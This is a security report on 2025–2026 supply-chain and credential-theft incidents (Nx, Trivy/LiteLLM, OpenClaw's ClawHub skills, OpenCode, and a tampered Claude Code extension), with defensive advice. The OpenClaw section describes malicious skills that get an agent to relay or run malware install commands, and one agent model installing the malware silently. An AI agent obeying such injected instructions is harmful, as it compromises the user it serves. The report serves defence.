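Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes one case from start to finish. An employee opened a code editor with the Nx Console add-on, which triggered an update and ran the malware. The malware stole the employee's GitHub token and published it, and the attackers first used the token later that day.

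Two days later, a group that Google calls UNC6426 was exploring the organisation's GitHub account with a tool that extracts secrets from automated build scripts. The tool gave the group the credentials of a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. The organisation had set up AWS to issue temporary credentials to its GitHub scripts whenever they needed to update its systems. On the third day, UNC6426 used the service account to request such credentials for itself.

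The role behind those credentials had far more permissions than it needed, including permission to create new roles. UNC6426 used it to create a role with full administrator rights, going from a stolen token to control of the cloud account in less than 72 hours. The group then opened stored files, shut down production servers and databases, and made all the organisation's internal repositories public. The organisation noticed on the third day and quickly removed the intruders.

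This is a much greater harm than the employee suffered. But it is a single case, and probably one of the worst, since organisations tend to call in Mandiant, which investigated it, when something has gone badly wrong. Google Cloud also reports how intruders first got in, based on Mandiant's investigations of break-ins at major cloud and online services in the second half of 2025. Although that period included the Nx attack, compromised software packages accounted for 3% of cases, compared with 17% for phone calls from impostors and 12% for phishing emails.

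### Later campaigns

On 16 September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud began spreading through npm. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm compromises*, the attackers, believed to be the group behind the Nx theft, got into more npm projects with tokens that were stolen in that theft and had not been cancelled. The worm then copied itself from one project to the next and made private repositories public, as the Nx thieves had done.

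TeamPCP, the credential thieves Google has tracked, ran a similar chain of attacks in early 2026, starting with Trivy, Aqua Security's tool for scanning software for known weaknesses. Trend Micro (2026) traces the attack to late February, when someone stole a Trivy token through the same kind of misconfigured GitHub script that had let attackers into Nx. Aqua began replacing its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, and the attackers may have seen the new ones. On 19 March, TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to insert malware into Trivy.

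LiteLLM, a Python library for using many companies' language models, ran Trivy as its security scanner. According to Phoenix Security's *TeamPCP Attack day 6 Backdoors LiteLLM*, the altered scanner almost certainly stole LiteLLM's token for publishing on PyPI, the Python equivalent of npm. On 24 March, TeamPCP published malicious versions of LiteLLM, and PyPI blocked the project about three hours later.

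The thieves had also become faster at using what they stole. Wiz's *Tracking TeamPCP* found that someone was testing credentials from the Trivy theft within hours of the first infections, and exploring victims' AWS accounts as little as 24 hours after that. Wiz thinks the speed suggests that TeamPCP used the credentials itself, but can't rule out that it shared them with others.

Nx was hit by a similar attack in May 2026. *Postmortem* (Hsu, 2026) describes how an Nx contributor ran a routine install in an unrelated project and received a malicious package from TanStack, another popular family of JavaScript tools. Within 74 seconds, the malware had taken the contributor's GitHub token and used it. The attackers had access to Nx's repositories for days without anyone noticing, and on 18 May they published a malicious version of Nx Console.

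A maintainer saw an automated email about an unexpected release and withdrew the version from Microsoft's marketplace 11 minutes later. It stayed on a second marketplace for about 36 minutes. Microsoft counted 28 installs, but Nx's data showed about 6,000 activations. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) identifies this version as the way into GitHub's systems. GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) says that attackers compromised one employee's device and that their claim to have copied about 3,800 internal repositories is broadly consistent with its findings. GitHub had no evidence that they had reached customers' repositories.

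According to Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached* (2026), the thieves reportedly offered the data for sale at upwards of $50,000. At $50,000, the price is about $13 per repository, even for the internal code of a company as well known as GitHub. If that price is any guide, the freelance developer was right to think her half-finished code wasn't worth protecting.

### Which safeguards would have worked

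Some package managers, the programs that download and install packages, can refuse any version younger than a chosen age. A week's delay would have kept out the malicious Nx and LiteLLM versions, which were available for only hours. The TanStack package was 77 minutes old when the Nx contributor installed it. That project had a seven-day delay in its settings, but it used an old version of pnpm that didn't support the setting and ignored it without a warning. Hsu advises using pnpm 10.16 or later and checking that the setting works.

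The main drawback of delaying updates is that security fixes also arrive late. In late 2025, Google Cloud saw attackers installing cryptocurrency miners within about 48 hours of the announcement of React2Shell, a flaw in a popular tool for building websites. Someone who runs a public website therefore needs to make exceptions for urgent fixes. Waiting is safer on a laptop, which strangers usually can't connect to directly.

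A delay also works only if a version number keeps referring to the same code. In the Trivy attack, TeamPCP redirected 76 of the 77 version labels for one component to malicious code, so scripts that specified an old version received the new malware. Developers can avoid this by identifying code by its fingerprint, as Nx now does for the scripts it uses on GitHub. A delay in a package manager also doesn't cover editor add-ons that update themselves, and the malware reached GitHub's employee through one of these.

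Google Cloud recommends using package managers that don't run install scripts, or running the necessary scripts in a sandbox. Blocking these scripts would have stopped the Nx malware from running on installation. Some legitimate packages need their scripts, so the user has to allow those individually. Blocking scripts also stops fewer kinds of attack than waiting before installing new versions. One malicious version of LiteLLM needed no install script because it ran whenever any Python program started, and the malicious Nx Console ran when the editor loaded it.

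Approving commands by hand would not have helped much, because a coding agent's request to install Nx looks the same whether or not the package is malicious. A network sandbox might not have helped either, since the malware sent the data it stole to GitHub, which developers have good reason to allow.

A GitHub token that expired after a day would have been useless by the time the Nx thieves began publishing private repositories two days later. A one-day limit would not have stopped the May 2026 attack, in which the thieves needed 74 seconds. Short lifetimes also offer little protection against an attacker who gets into an automated system and can request fresh credentials, as UNC6426 did.

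Limiting what a token can do helps no matter how fast the attackers move. Google Cloud says the thieves would have had less room to move through the organisation if the employee's token had covered only the repositories needed for the job. If the AWS role had been able to update existing systems but not create new roles, UNC6426 might never have become an administrator.

After the 2025 attack, Nx stopped using a stored npm token and adopted npm's Trusted Publisher system, in which npm accepts a release because it comes from the project's own build process. This blocks the method used in August 2025, but an attacker who takes over the build process can still publish. The TanStack attackers did this, so their malicious packages carried valid provenance and looked like genuine releases. Nx now also requires a second person to approve a release, which takes a small team a few minutes and would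 probably have prevented the malicious Nx Console release.

Keeping production credentials off laptops prevents malware from stealing them there. In the case Google Cloud reported, however, the attacker used a GitHub token to reach AWS credentials through the organisation's build scripts, so the AWS credentials didn't have to be on the laptop. For an employer, the safeguard is therefore incomplete unless those scripts also have limited permissions. A developer can also keep the GitHub token in a password manager that supplies it only when needed, as Nx now requires of its contributors. However, the malware of May 2026 also copied the contents of the password manager 1Password if its command-line tool was unlocked.

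Suppose, with invented numbers, that the freelance developer has a 1 in 500 chance each year of installing a package like this, and that cleaning up would cost her $2,000 in lost work. Removing the whole risk would be worth $4 a year to her, or eight minutes of her time at $30 an hour. Setting a release delay takes about that long, and she only has to do it once. Limiting her GitHub token to her current client's repositories might take another ten minutes, and it mainly protects the client.

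A company with 100 developers facing the same odds would expect one infected laptop every five years. If intruders destroyed its production systems after 5% of those infections, at a cost of $5 million each time, the expected loss would be $50,000 a year. That would justify paying someone for several weeks to find and remove excess permissions in its build scripts.

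## Malicious skills for the personal agent OpenClaw, early 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that runs on its user's computer and takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, launched it in 2025 as Clawdbot. He renamed it twice, the second time at the end of January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* (2026). By March it had more than two million active users, according to Moonlock's *Atomic macOS stealer is mimicking an AI agent tool for Mac* (2026). Many of them are hobbyists who have never published code.

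Users give OpenClaw new abilities by installing skills. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular job, such as summarising a YouTube video. The main file, SKILL.md, is mostly ordinary prose. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) points out that a skill with little or no program code can still have real effects, because the agent can run commands and read files when it follows the instructions.

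ClawHub is the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills. At first, anyone with a GitHub account could publish there almost immediately, and nobody reviewed what they uploaded. The marketplace had fewer than 3,000 skills at the start of February 2026 and more than 65,000 by late June.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. An OpenClaw agent narrates Koi's analysis, but a human researcher, Oren Yomtov, validated every finding.

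Roughly half of the ClawHavoc skills were advertised as tools for cryptocurrency or Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Others were advertised as tools for summarising YouTube videos, updating software or connecting the agent to Gmail. Another 29 had names such as "clawhubb", to catch people who mistyped the name of ClawHub's command-line tool.

Users downloaded the malware separately from the skills, by following instructions in the skills' documentation. A "Prerequisites" section claimed that the skill needed another program to work. Mac users had to copy a command from a web page and paste it into Terminal. The command was encoded, so most people could not see that it downloaded a program from the attackers' server. Windows users had to download a password-protected ZIP file, which antivirus scanners cannot look inside.

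On a Mac, the download was Atomic Stealer, infostealer malware that copies saved passwords, session cookies, keys and cryptocurrency wallets in bulk. Criminals rent it on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. On Windows, the download was a trojan that could record what the user typed.

Three of the six malicious skills outside the campaign needed no extra download. Two were Polymarket search tools with one hidden line of code that gave the attacker control of the computer whenever someone ran a search. The third, a fake weather tool, sent the agent's credentials file to an outside address.

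Other researchers reached different totals. Paul McCarty of OpenSourceMalware, a group that tracks malicious packages, found 386 malicious skills in the first days of February. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites the security company Antiy's count of at least 1,184, all from twelve accounts, one of which published 677. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) lists only 76, because its researchers confirmed each one by hand and did not have time to check everything their scanner had flagged. Koi's total reached 824 by 16 February, but ClawHub had grown so quickly that the malicious share of its skills fell to under 8%. Attackers can publish more copies of a skill for free, so these counts are a poor measure of how many people the campaign hurt.

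### Downloads and victims

Nobody appears to have published a count of confirmed victims. Koi's and Trend Micro's analyses of the malware describe what it can steal, but neither describes anyone who lost anything.

The most popular publisher in McCarty's count had almost 7,000 downloads across all its skills. If each came from a different person, that would be about a third of 1% of OpenClaw's users. But *Towards Secure Agent Skills* says the attackers inflated their download counts to appear above legitimate skills, and some people who downloaded a skill must have stopped at the prerequisite. The figure leaves out every other publisher, though. 1Password's vice-president of product found that a skill for Twitter, then the most downloaded on ClawHub, led to malware, according to Infobae's *Las extensiones de habilidades para OpenClaw encubren malware* (2026).

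### What a thief can turn into money

When Trend Micro ran the malware on a Mac, a fake dialogue box asked for the user's password. The malware then collected Apple Notes, keychain passwords, and documents from the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders. It can also take Telegram and Discord messages, the files of more than a hundred kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, and cookies, passwords and saved credit cards from 19 browsers.

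Wallets are the easiest of these to turn into money. No bank can reverse the transfer, so the thief doesn't need a money mule. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted 158,000 thefts from personal wallets in 2025, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* (2025). At least 80,000 people lost a total of $713 million, an average of up to $8,900 each. A loss of that size would cover almost nine months' rental of Atomic Stealer. A few large thefts probably pull the average up, and the figures cover every method of stealing from a wallet.

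Session cookies are worth less individually, but far more people have them. They keep a browser logged in to a site, so a thief who copies one may be able to use the account without the password. Okta, which sells sign-in software, examined data from 5,871 infected computers that someone released on Telegram on 2 August 2026. It counted the login tokens for each provider and how many had not yet expired:

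| Provider | Computers with a token | Tokens | Unexpired on 2 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4,144 | 9,829 | 9,213 |
| Microsoft | 1,753 | 2,491 | 1,763 |
| Anthropic | 404 | 561 | 164 |
| Cursor | 26 | 32 | 16 |

An unexpired token may still fail if the owner has signed out or the provider has blocked it. But 94% of the Google tokens were unexpired, and a Google account often includes the mailbox that receives password resets for the owner's other accounts.

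Saved passwords are losing value. Boyton and Sancho, in *From Stealers to Systems*, attribute this partly to passkeys, which let people sign in with a key stored on their device instead of a password that a thief could reuse.

Thieves have started to collect AI accounts as well. Coker (2026) reported on 15 October, in *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials*, that the latest versions of the Aoki infostealer take API keys and login tokens for Claude, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and GitHub Copilot. Earlier versions took data only from browsers, wallets and password managers. Symantec, which analysed Aoki, says a thief can resell a stolen AI key or use it at the victim's expense. About a week later, the security company Check Point said it could not confirm that anyone had resold or reused the credentials Aoki collects, according to Clubic's *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s’intéresse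 grandement à vos comptes et sessions*.

Rubín explains in *Infostealers Have Found a New Target* that many infostealers receive their list of files to steal from a server. Criminals using these can often add another AI tool by updating the list, and the new rule then reaches computers they have already infected. A hobbyist's login is probably worth little, particularly if it belongs to a fixed monthly subscription, but a thief who only has to add a line to a list can steal it with almost no extra effort.

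### How much the agent added

Criminals also spread Atomic Stealer without OpenClaw. Before ClawHavoc, they used pirated Mac software and fake help pages. In March 2026, the antivirus company Kaspersky found that search ads for "Claude Code download" and "OpenClaw download" led to the same malware, according to TechRadar's *Infostealers are being disguised as Claude Code*. The ads linked to copies of the official pages, with a command to paste into Terminal. This looked normal because people install the real Claude Code the same way.

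These other routes probably account for nearly all infections. Rubín's employer, Gen, which makes Norton antivirus, detected infostealers on the devices of more than 3.3 million customers in the first half of 2026, and over 500,000 in every month. The software will have blocked many of these, so the detections can't be compared directly with ClawHavoc's 7,000 downloads. But even if every download had led to an infection, ClawHavoc would have been a small part of the problem.

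The agent made the trick easier partly by passing the attackers' instructions on to the user. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) examined a "Yahoo Finance" skill that had no finance functions and existed only to get the agent to relay the fake prerequisite. People may trust a set-up step from their own assistant more than one on a strange website.

Second, the agent could run the command itself. In Trend Micro's tests, the agent recognised the trick and stopped when it ran on Claude Opus 4.5. With GPT-4o, an older model, it either installed the fake program silently or kept prompting the user to install it. The malware still needed the Mac's password, and then permission to control Finder, the Mac's file manager. OpenClaw users may already have granted that permission.

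A better model is not a complete defence. On 23 April 2026, the security company Field Effect responded to an incident in which Atomic Stealer ran through a Claude Code session inside the Cursor editor. Someone appears to have tricked the user into giving the agent the instructions.

A few later skills did things that an ordinary infostealer can't. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found one that posed as an adviser on banks and brokers and sent users to products through its publisher's affiliate links. Another had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency to launch a "meme" coin, which the operator had arranged to buy first at the lowest price. Neither skill needed malware, because the agent itself gave the advice or made the payment. The affiliate scheme might leave users with a slightly worse bank account, but the coin scheme risked any money the agent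 could spend.

### What ClawHub changed

McCarty says that when he first reported the skills, Steinberger replied that he was too busy to deal with them. Soon afterwards, ClawHub added a way to report skills and began requiring publishers' GitHub accounts to be at least a week old. The age requirement hardly slows down an attacker who can create accounts in advance.

ClawHub then began checking skills with VirusTotal, which runs files past many antivirus engines, and with its own scanner, ClawScan. The attackers moved to the comments, which the scanners did not examine. Help Net Security's *Fake troubleshooting tip on ClawHub leads to infostealer infection* (2026) describes comments that looked like technical advice but contained a command to install Atomic Stealer. They appeared under popular, legitimate skills for Trello and Slack.

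Unit 42 still found five malicious skills available for download between February and May. One had a 22-megabyte file, mostly padding, which was too large for many scanners to process. Two appeared on 17 May and used the ClawHavoc prerequisite trick and a different infostealer. ClawHub's automated audit had marked one of them "Pass". OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts, and on 1 June it announced that NVIDIA would also help screen skills. Unit 42 found far fewer malicious skills than Koi's 341, but does not claim to have found them all.

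Xiong and Zhang tested how reliable the scanners are. Three scanners had each given a verdict on 61,990 skills, and they disagreed about 38% of them. Two people also reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The scanners missed between 39% and 78% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look. The 180 skills came from a pool of only 276. A skill could also need a closer look without being malware, so the scanners may do better against outright theft.

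Other marketplaces have the same problem. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes fake versions of popular coding-agent skills that someone has published since July. They install an infostealer on Windows. On 26 November, 487 public GitHub repositories still contained the infostealer. One of the skills was still on the marketplace skills.sh and had passed three security audits.

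### Safeguards for a hobbyist

The simplest protection is to install few skills. Popularity is a poor way to choose them, as the Twitter skill shows, and 78% of the skills that Xiong and Zhang examined had neither a star nor a comment. Avoiding skills that ask for powerful access would rule out most of them, since 85% of those they could read mentioned things like shell commands, network access or credentials. A more useful rule is to refuse any skill that requires a program from an unfamiliar link or a command that the user can't read, which would have stopped nearly all of ClawHavoc. Koi offers a skill that checks others against its list of malicious skills, but Koi later found fake security scanners on ClawHub, so it is safer to get the skill through the link on Koi's own site.

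Someone who owns cryptocurrency should keep the wallet off the computer that runs the agent. Suppose a hobbyist has a 1 in 500 chance each year of running an infostealer (an invented probability) and would lose $8,900. Moving the wallet would then save an average of about $18 a year, equal to a little over half an hour at $30 an hour, which is more than enough time to move it once. A person with a large balance has a much better reason to do so, especially as ClawHavoc used cryptocurrency as bait more often than anything else.

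A separate computer protects more than the wallet, and Trend Micro recommends one for testing unfamiliar skills. But someone without cryptocurrency might mainly lose a weekend to resetting accounts. If avoiding that is worth $500 to her, the same odds make full protection worth $1 a year, too little to justify buying a second machine. An old laptop is a better choice if she already has one. A separate user account on the same computer is free and keeps the agent away from her main account's files and browser, though the protection may fail if she types an administrator's password into a fake prompt.

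Either arrangement works only if she doesn't log the agent in to all her accounts. An agent with full access to her main mailbox exposes her most important account, even if it runs on a spare laptop. She could give it its own email address and forward only the messages it needs, though this would make it less useful.

Second-factor sign-in, which requires a code or a device as well as a password, is worth having because it makes a stolen password much less useful. It may not stop a thief who has a working session token. After an infection, Rubín recommends using a clean device to end all sessions, replace API keys and change passwords. People who run an agent on a work computer should then call their employer, since the stolen files may include the company's credentials.

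## Stolen API keys at OpenCode, October 2026

On 17 October 2026, OpenCode confirmed that an intruder had got into one of its systems the night before and might have copied customers' API keys for AI services. Some customers found charges of hundreds of dollars on their accounts. Unlike the Nx malware and ClawHavoc, this theft didn't require running code on the victim's computer, because the customers had stored their keys with OpenCode.

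OpenCode is an open-source coding agent that works with models from many companies. Its chief executive claimed in July that it had about 13 million monthly users, as Poireault (2026) reports in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*.

### What Console stored

The agent runs on the user's computer. Console is a separate, paid online service that lets a team share access to AI models. The team saves its OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys in Console, which attaches the right key to each member's requests without ever showing them the key.

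With this arrangement, the team doesn't need a copy of the key on every laptop, where an infostealer could find it, and employees who leave can't take it with them. But a single break-in can expose the keys of many customers.

Some of these people would probably have preferred not to use an API key. In 2026 Anthropic stopped letting people use Claude subscriptions in other companies' tools, according to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, and OpenCode removed its subscription login for Claude in March. Anyone who wanted Claude in OpenCode then needed an API key. A stolen key could cost its owner much more than a stolen subscription login, because API use is billed by the amount used, while a subscription mostly costs a fixed amount each month.

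### What OpenCode disclosed

OpenCode told affected customers by email that someone had accessed "a legacy system that we were in the process of decommissioning". It said the breach affected 1.4% of Console users, all of whom had linked outside providers, and that anyone who hadn't received the email was unaffected. Dax Raad, a co-founder, said that keys saved in the local app never reach the company.

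Clubic's *OpenCode piraté, des clés API exposées et des utilisateurs facturés* points out that OpenCode gave no count of accounts or keys, so it is hard to turn 1.4% into a number of people. While 1.4% of 13 million is 182,000, the 13 million includes people who use only the local app, and Console probably has far fewer users.

The company also didn't say how the attackers got in or how long they stayed. It didn't explain how it had stored the keys either, according to Financiarul's *Breșa OpenCode a adus unor utilizatori taxări de peste 1.000 de dolari*. Raad said the attackers kept trying to get into OpenCode's systems for 48 hours. Meanwhile, the AI models his team used to analyse the malicious code kept refusing because the code triggered their safety filters. The work went better once OpenAI gave the team access to models with fewer restrictions. OpenCode doesn't appear to have published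 the cause or a final count of victims since then.

### What users lost, and who paid

The only figures for individual losses are self-reported. Infobae reports that Colin Parsons found $449 in charges, $281 from OpenAI and $168 from Anthropic. Another user reported more than $700 of OpenAI usage before disconnecting the key, and Preston Zeller put his losses at $1,700. People with large bills are more likely to post about them, so the typical loss was probably smaller, and some people whose keys leaked may have lost nothing.

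Several users learned of the theft from their bills before OpenCode told them. Chris Sinco said his spending alerts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all went off before he went to bed.

Anthropic revoked the keys it believed the thieves had, and Google suspended projects where it detected misuse. OpenAI said it had worked with OpenCode to restore customers' access and return the credits used in the attack. Raad said refunds were under way, but the reports don't say whether Anthropic or Google refunded anyone. No later account appears to confirm that everyone was refunded.

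Anthropic had refunded customers in a similar case two months earlier. Thieves with stolen login sessions had used up people's Claude allowances and run up charges, according to Subscription Insider's *Anthropic Refunds Claude Users After Stolen Sessions Drain Usage* (2026).

Google was less generous with a small team of developers earlier in 2026. The team usually spent about $180 a month on AI, but a thief used its Gemini key to run up a bill of $82,314, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team*. Google replied that customers are responsible for securing their own credentials, and it had not reduced the bill when the article was published.

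### The distillation claim

OpenCode described the theft as "related to a large scale distillation attack". Distillation means training one model on the output of another, usually a cheaper model on a more expensive one.

The claim is plausible because distillation takes a very large number of answers, and a company that wanted them without permission would have good reason to spread its requests across many legitimate customers' accounts. Financiarul adds that stolen keys can give access to people in countries where American companies restrict their models.

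Some specialists called the claim unproven and suggested it might be an ordinary breach. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, objected to calling a cyberattack to steal keys "distillation" and said it wasn't clear how the heavy usage related to training. OpenCode hasn't published evidence that anyone trained a model on the answers. Reselling access could also explain the heavy use of many keys at once, so the bills alone can't show whether the answers were used for training.

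The victims' bills are the same whether or not the thieves wanted training data. If they did, every working key was useful to them, including those of people with nothing else worth stealing.

### Why thieves want anyone's key

A stolen AI key works immediately for whoever holds it, and the provider bills the owner, whereas most stolen data is worth something only to a thief who learns about its owner. The thief can check a key with one request costing a fraction of a cent, so he doesn't need to guess which victims are worth his time. C in the attacker's sum from earlier is close to zero once he has the key.

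He can also sell the access, which security people call LLMjacking, according to SC Media's *12K hardcoded API keys and passwords found in public LLM training data*. Thieves were already sharing stolen keys in 2023, when Vice reported on someone who had collected OpenAI keys from code posted publicly on Replit, a site for programming together. Many of the owners apparently didn't realise their code contained the keys.

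Thieves can search code for keys automatically. In *~$2200 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from leaked client-side key*, a developer describes accidentally including his Gemini key in the public code of a web app. He is fairly sure that an automated scanner found it by downloading the code of many such sites and testing anything that looked like a key.

If a thief gets the freelance developer's API key, source code and chat history, the code is probably worth almost nothing to him. The chat history might contain something embarrassing, but blackmailing her with it would take time and might not work. He can use the key within seconds without knowing her name.

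The order may be different for her. She can cancel the key and perhaps get a refund. A leak of her chat history is less likely to hurt her, but the harm could last longer because she can't make a stranger forget what she told a chatbot about her health. Her code may also contain other keys, as about a fifth of the private repositories in GitGuardian's Nx count did.

Ranking data by how secret it is can hide the financial risk of stolen API keys. METR (2026), the AI-testing organisation that lost about $600,000 in credits, sorts its data into four levels of sensitivity and puts API keys for public models on the second-lowest, alongside unpublished test results for those models. That may be reasonable for secrecy, but a thief can run up a bill with the keys and not with the test results.

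A breach that exposes no keys is much less urgent. In November 2025, an attacker copied the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some OpenAI API customers from Mixpanel, an analytics company. *OpenAI API's analytics provider faces data breach* (Shrivastava, 2025) reports that no keys or chats leaked and that OpenAI told customers they didn't need to replace anything. The main risk was phishing, which most of these customers probably already faced.

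### Hard limits, alerts and automatic top-ups

The most useful safeguard against a stolen key is a spending limit. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes two controls. A spend alert sends a message when spending reaches a chosen amount, but the key keeps working. A hard limit makes further requests fail, although spending can go slightly over the amount before it takes effect. To set a hard limit, the user must enter a monthly limit and turn on "Enforce a hard limit".

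OpenAI has changed more than once whether its spending caps block requests. In May 2024, Willison welcomed a new monthly cap that rejected any requests above it. Later, a user reported in *Project limits not being respected* that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed the caps now only sent notifications. Hard limits returned on 22 July 2026, according to Torii, a software company. A developer who set a cap years ago should check that it still blocks requests.

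OpenAI also sets its own monthly ceiling for each account, but this can be far higher than an ordinary user would expect. The ceiling rises automatically with the total amount of credit the customer has ever bought. The table compares the ceilings in late September 2026 with those in late November, from two versions of OpenAI's *Rate limits*:

| Total credit bought | Monthly ceiling, September | Monthly ceiling, November |
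|---|---|---|
| $5 | $100 | $500 |
| $100 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| $500 | $5,000 | $200,000 |

Someone who spends $20 a month reaches the $200,000 ceiling in just over two years. New accounts pay in advance, and OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* says that automatic top-up is on by default. When the balance runs low, OpenAI charges the customer's card for more credit. Those charges also count as purchases under these rules, so a thief's spending could raise the account to that ceiling sooner.

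Suppose the freelance developer has bought $500 of credit over the years and has $20 left when someone steals her key. Her settings determine how much she could lose in a month:

| Her settings | Largest possible loss in a month |
|---|---|
| Automatic top-up on, no limits | up to $200,000, if her card keeps paying |
| The same, with an alert at $50 | still up to $200,000, if she doesn't see the alert |
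| Automatic top-up limited to $50 a month | about $70 |
| Automatic top-up off | about $20 |
| Hard limit of $50 | about $50 |

Her bank would probably decline the charges long before they reached $200,000. OpenAI warns that a prepaid balance isn't an instant cutoff either. Any spending after the credit runs out becomes a negative balance, which OpenAI deducts from the next purchase. Hard limits also reset each month, so a thief she hasn't noticed could spend another $50 the next month.

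An alert reduces losses only if the owner responds quickly. If a thief spends a hypothetical $100 an hour and the alert arrives at midnight, an owner who reads it at 8 a.m. has lost another $800. Alerts are still worth having alongside a hard limit, because they warn the owner while there is still time to cancel the key.

METR's stolen key drew on free credits, and METR had no way to cap spending on it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. The theft went on for three weeks because METR's researchers normally use models so heavily that the extra traffic was hard to spot. Someone who spends $20 a month would notice a theft like this much sooner.

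Refunds are a weak substitute for a limit. OpenAI generally does not refund credits, though it may refund used credits if it confirms that the use was unauthorised or finds a billing error. The key's owner has to persuade OpenAI and may be short of the money until it decides.

### Is a hard limit worth the trouble?

Suppose the freelance developer has a 1 in 500 chance each year of losing $1,700 through a stolen key (the odds are invented). A $50 hard limit would save her $1,650 if it happened, or $3.30 a year on average. At $30 an hour, that is worth six to seven minutes of her time each year, and setting the limit probably takes only a few minutes, once. If she also has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an $82,000 bill, the limit saves her about another $8 a year on average, so most of its value comes from preventing the rare huge bill.

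When a business reaches a hard spending limit, its own product stops working too, and a thief with the key could deliberately use up the allowance. Giving each project its own key and limit can reduce this problem, so that a theft from a coding tool doesn't shut down the company's website.

The spending limit must also be set with the company that issued the key. Vercel, a web-hosting company, lets customers set budgets on AI requests that go through its gateway (Philemon, McKenney and Zheng, *AI Gateway now supports team and project spend budgets*, 2026). But a thief who copies an OpenAI key out of such a service can send requests straight to OpenAI, where the gateway's budget doesn't apply.

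### Keys stored with other companies

OpenCode is one of several companies that leaked customers' keys in 2026. Attackers who broke into Vercel that spring went through customers' environment variables. According to Trend Micro, one customer said OpenAI had sent a leaked-key warning on 10 April, nine days before Vercel announced the break-in. In August, a breach at Zeabur, a Taiwanese cloud platform, exposed users' OpenAI and Anthropic keys and left some users with unauthorised charges. Zeabur's founder promised compensation, according to the OECD's *Zeabur Cloud Platform Breach Exposes AI Service API Keys, Causes User Losses* (2026).

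A person working alone can keep a key in the local app and has little reason to store it in a service built for teams. A team may reasonably decide that the convenience is worth the risk, but should create a separate key for that service with a low limit.

Removing a key from Console doesn't cancel it, because the provider will still accept it from anyone who has a copy. The owner has to revoke it on the provider's site. Safeguard, a software-security company, advises creating the replacement first so that nothing stops working. A hobbyist with no product to keep running should revoke the old key straight away, because each hour of delay costs money. Keys are also worth revoking when their owner leaves a service, since OpenCode's intruder found these ones in a system the company was about to shut down.

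## The tampered Claude Code extension, October 2026

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI agents, based on Microsoft's VS Code. On 29 October 2026, its extension marketplace distributed a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension, which developers install to use Anthropic's coding agent inside the editor. It tried to give an attacker lasting access to the computers of developers who installed it. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the attack affected at most 5,000 users.

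As at OpenCode, the attack began with a key that one company had entrusted to another, but this time the attackers used it to reach users' own machines.

### From one key to the marketplace

Cursor published a fuller account on 13 November. It had been using Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. Cursor shared data with Fireworks through a folder in online storage, and gave it a key that could read the folder but not change anything in it. Attackers obtained that key. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* sets out what they did next:

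1. They copied records of users' sessions with Cursor's coding agents. Most of these dated from 2025, and some contained credentials that nobody had blacked out.
2. They used those credentials to open some of the online tools that Cursor uses internally. There they found archived code, customer-support data and credentials that users had sent to the support staff.
3. They used another stolen credential to put tampered copies of Claude Code in the marketplace's cache, the store of ready copies that it sends to people who request a download.

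The copies were available from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time, a little over 11 hours. Cursor first named version 2.1.313 and later added 2.1.312.

The key that Fireworks held had narrow permissions, as security guides recommend, but the folder it could read contained other keys. Customers don't normally have logins for Cursor's internal tools, so some of the sessions probably belonged to Cursor staff. If the credentials came from the 2025 records, they had stayed valid for at least nine months.

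Fireworks was broken into twice in October, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*. In the second break-in, on 24 October, someone got in through an outside cloud provider. Inc. Russia links Cursor's loss to the second break-in. If that is right, the attackers took five days to get from the key to the marketplace.

A warning from Fireworks would have come too late. Notion, a note-taking software company that was also a Fireworks customer, heard about the break-in on the evening of 2 November, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to the Fireworks AI Hack*. Cursor's own monitoring detected the intruders. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports that Cursor cancelled the Fireworks key and replaced the exposed credentials, but the attackers already had a credential that let them publish extensions. Cursor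 detected the last malicious activity on 1 November, three days after the tampered extension appeared.

### What the extension did

Most of the tampered extension was the real Claude Code. The attackers had added code at the start of one file, and that code ran as soon as the editor loaded the file. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* describes an analysis by Phorion, a Mac security company.

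The added code tried to set up remote access through SSH, a standard way to log in to one computer from another. It added the attackers' key to the list of keys that the victim's computer accepts. It then opened a connection to the attackers' server, and they could use that connection to get back in. A home router normally blocks strangers from connecting to a laptop, but it allows connections that the laptop starts. The malware also set itself to restart after a reboot, and it kept running when the user closed the editor.

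The extension also sent the attackers details about the machine, including the username, the folder the developer was working in, the email address set up in Git (the program most developers use to track changes to code) and the public network address. It also sent the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like keys, tokens or passwords, so the attackers could learn that a developer had an AWS key without getting the key.

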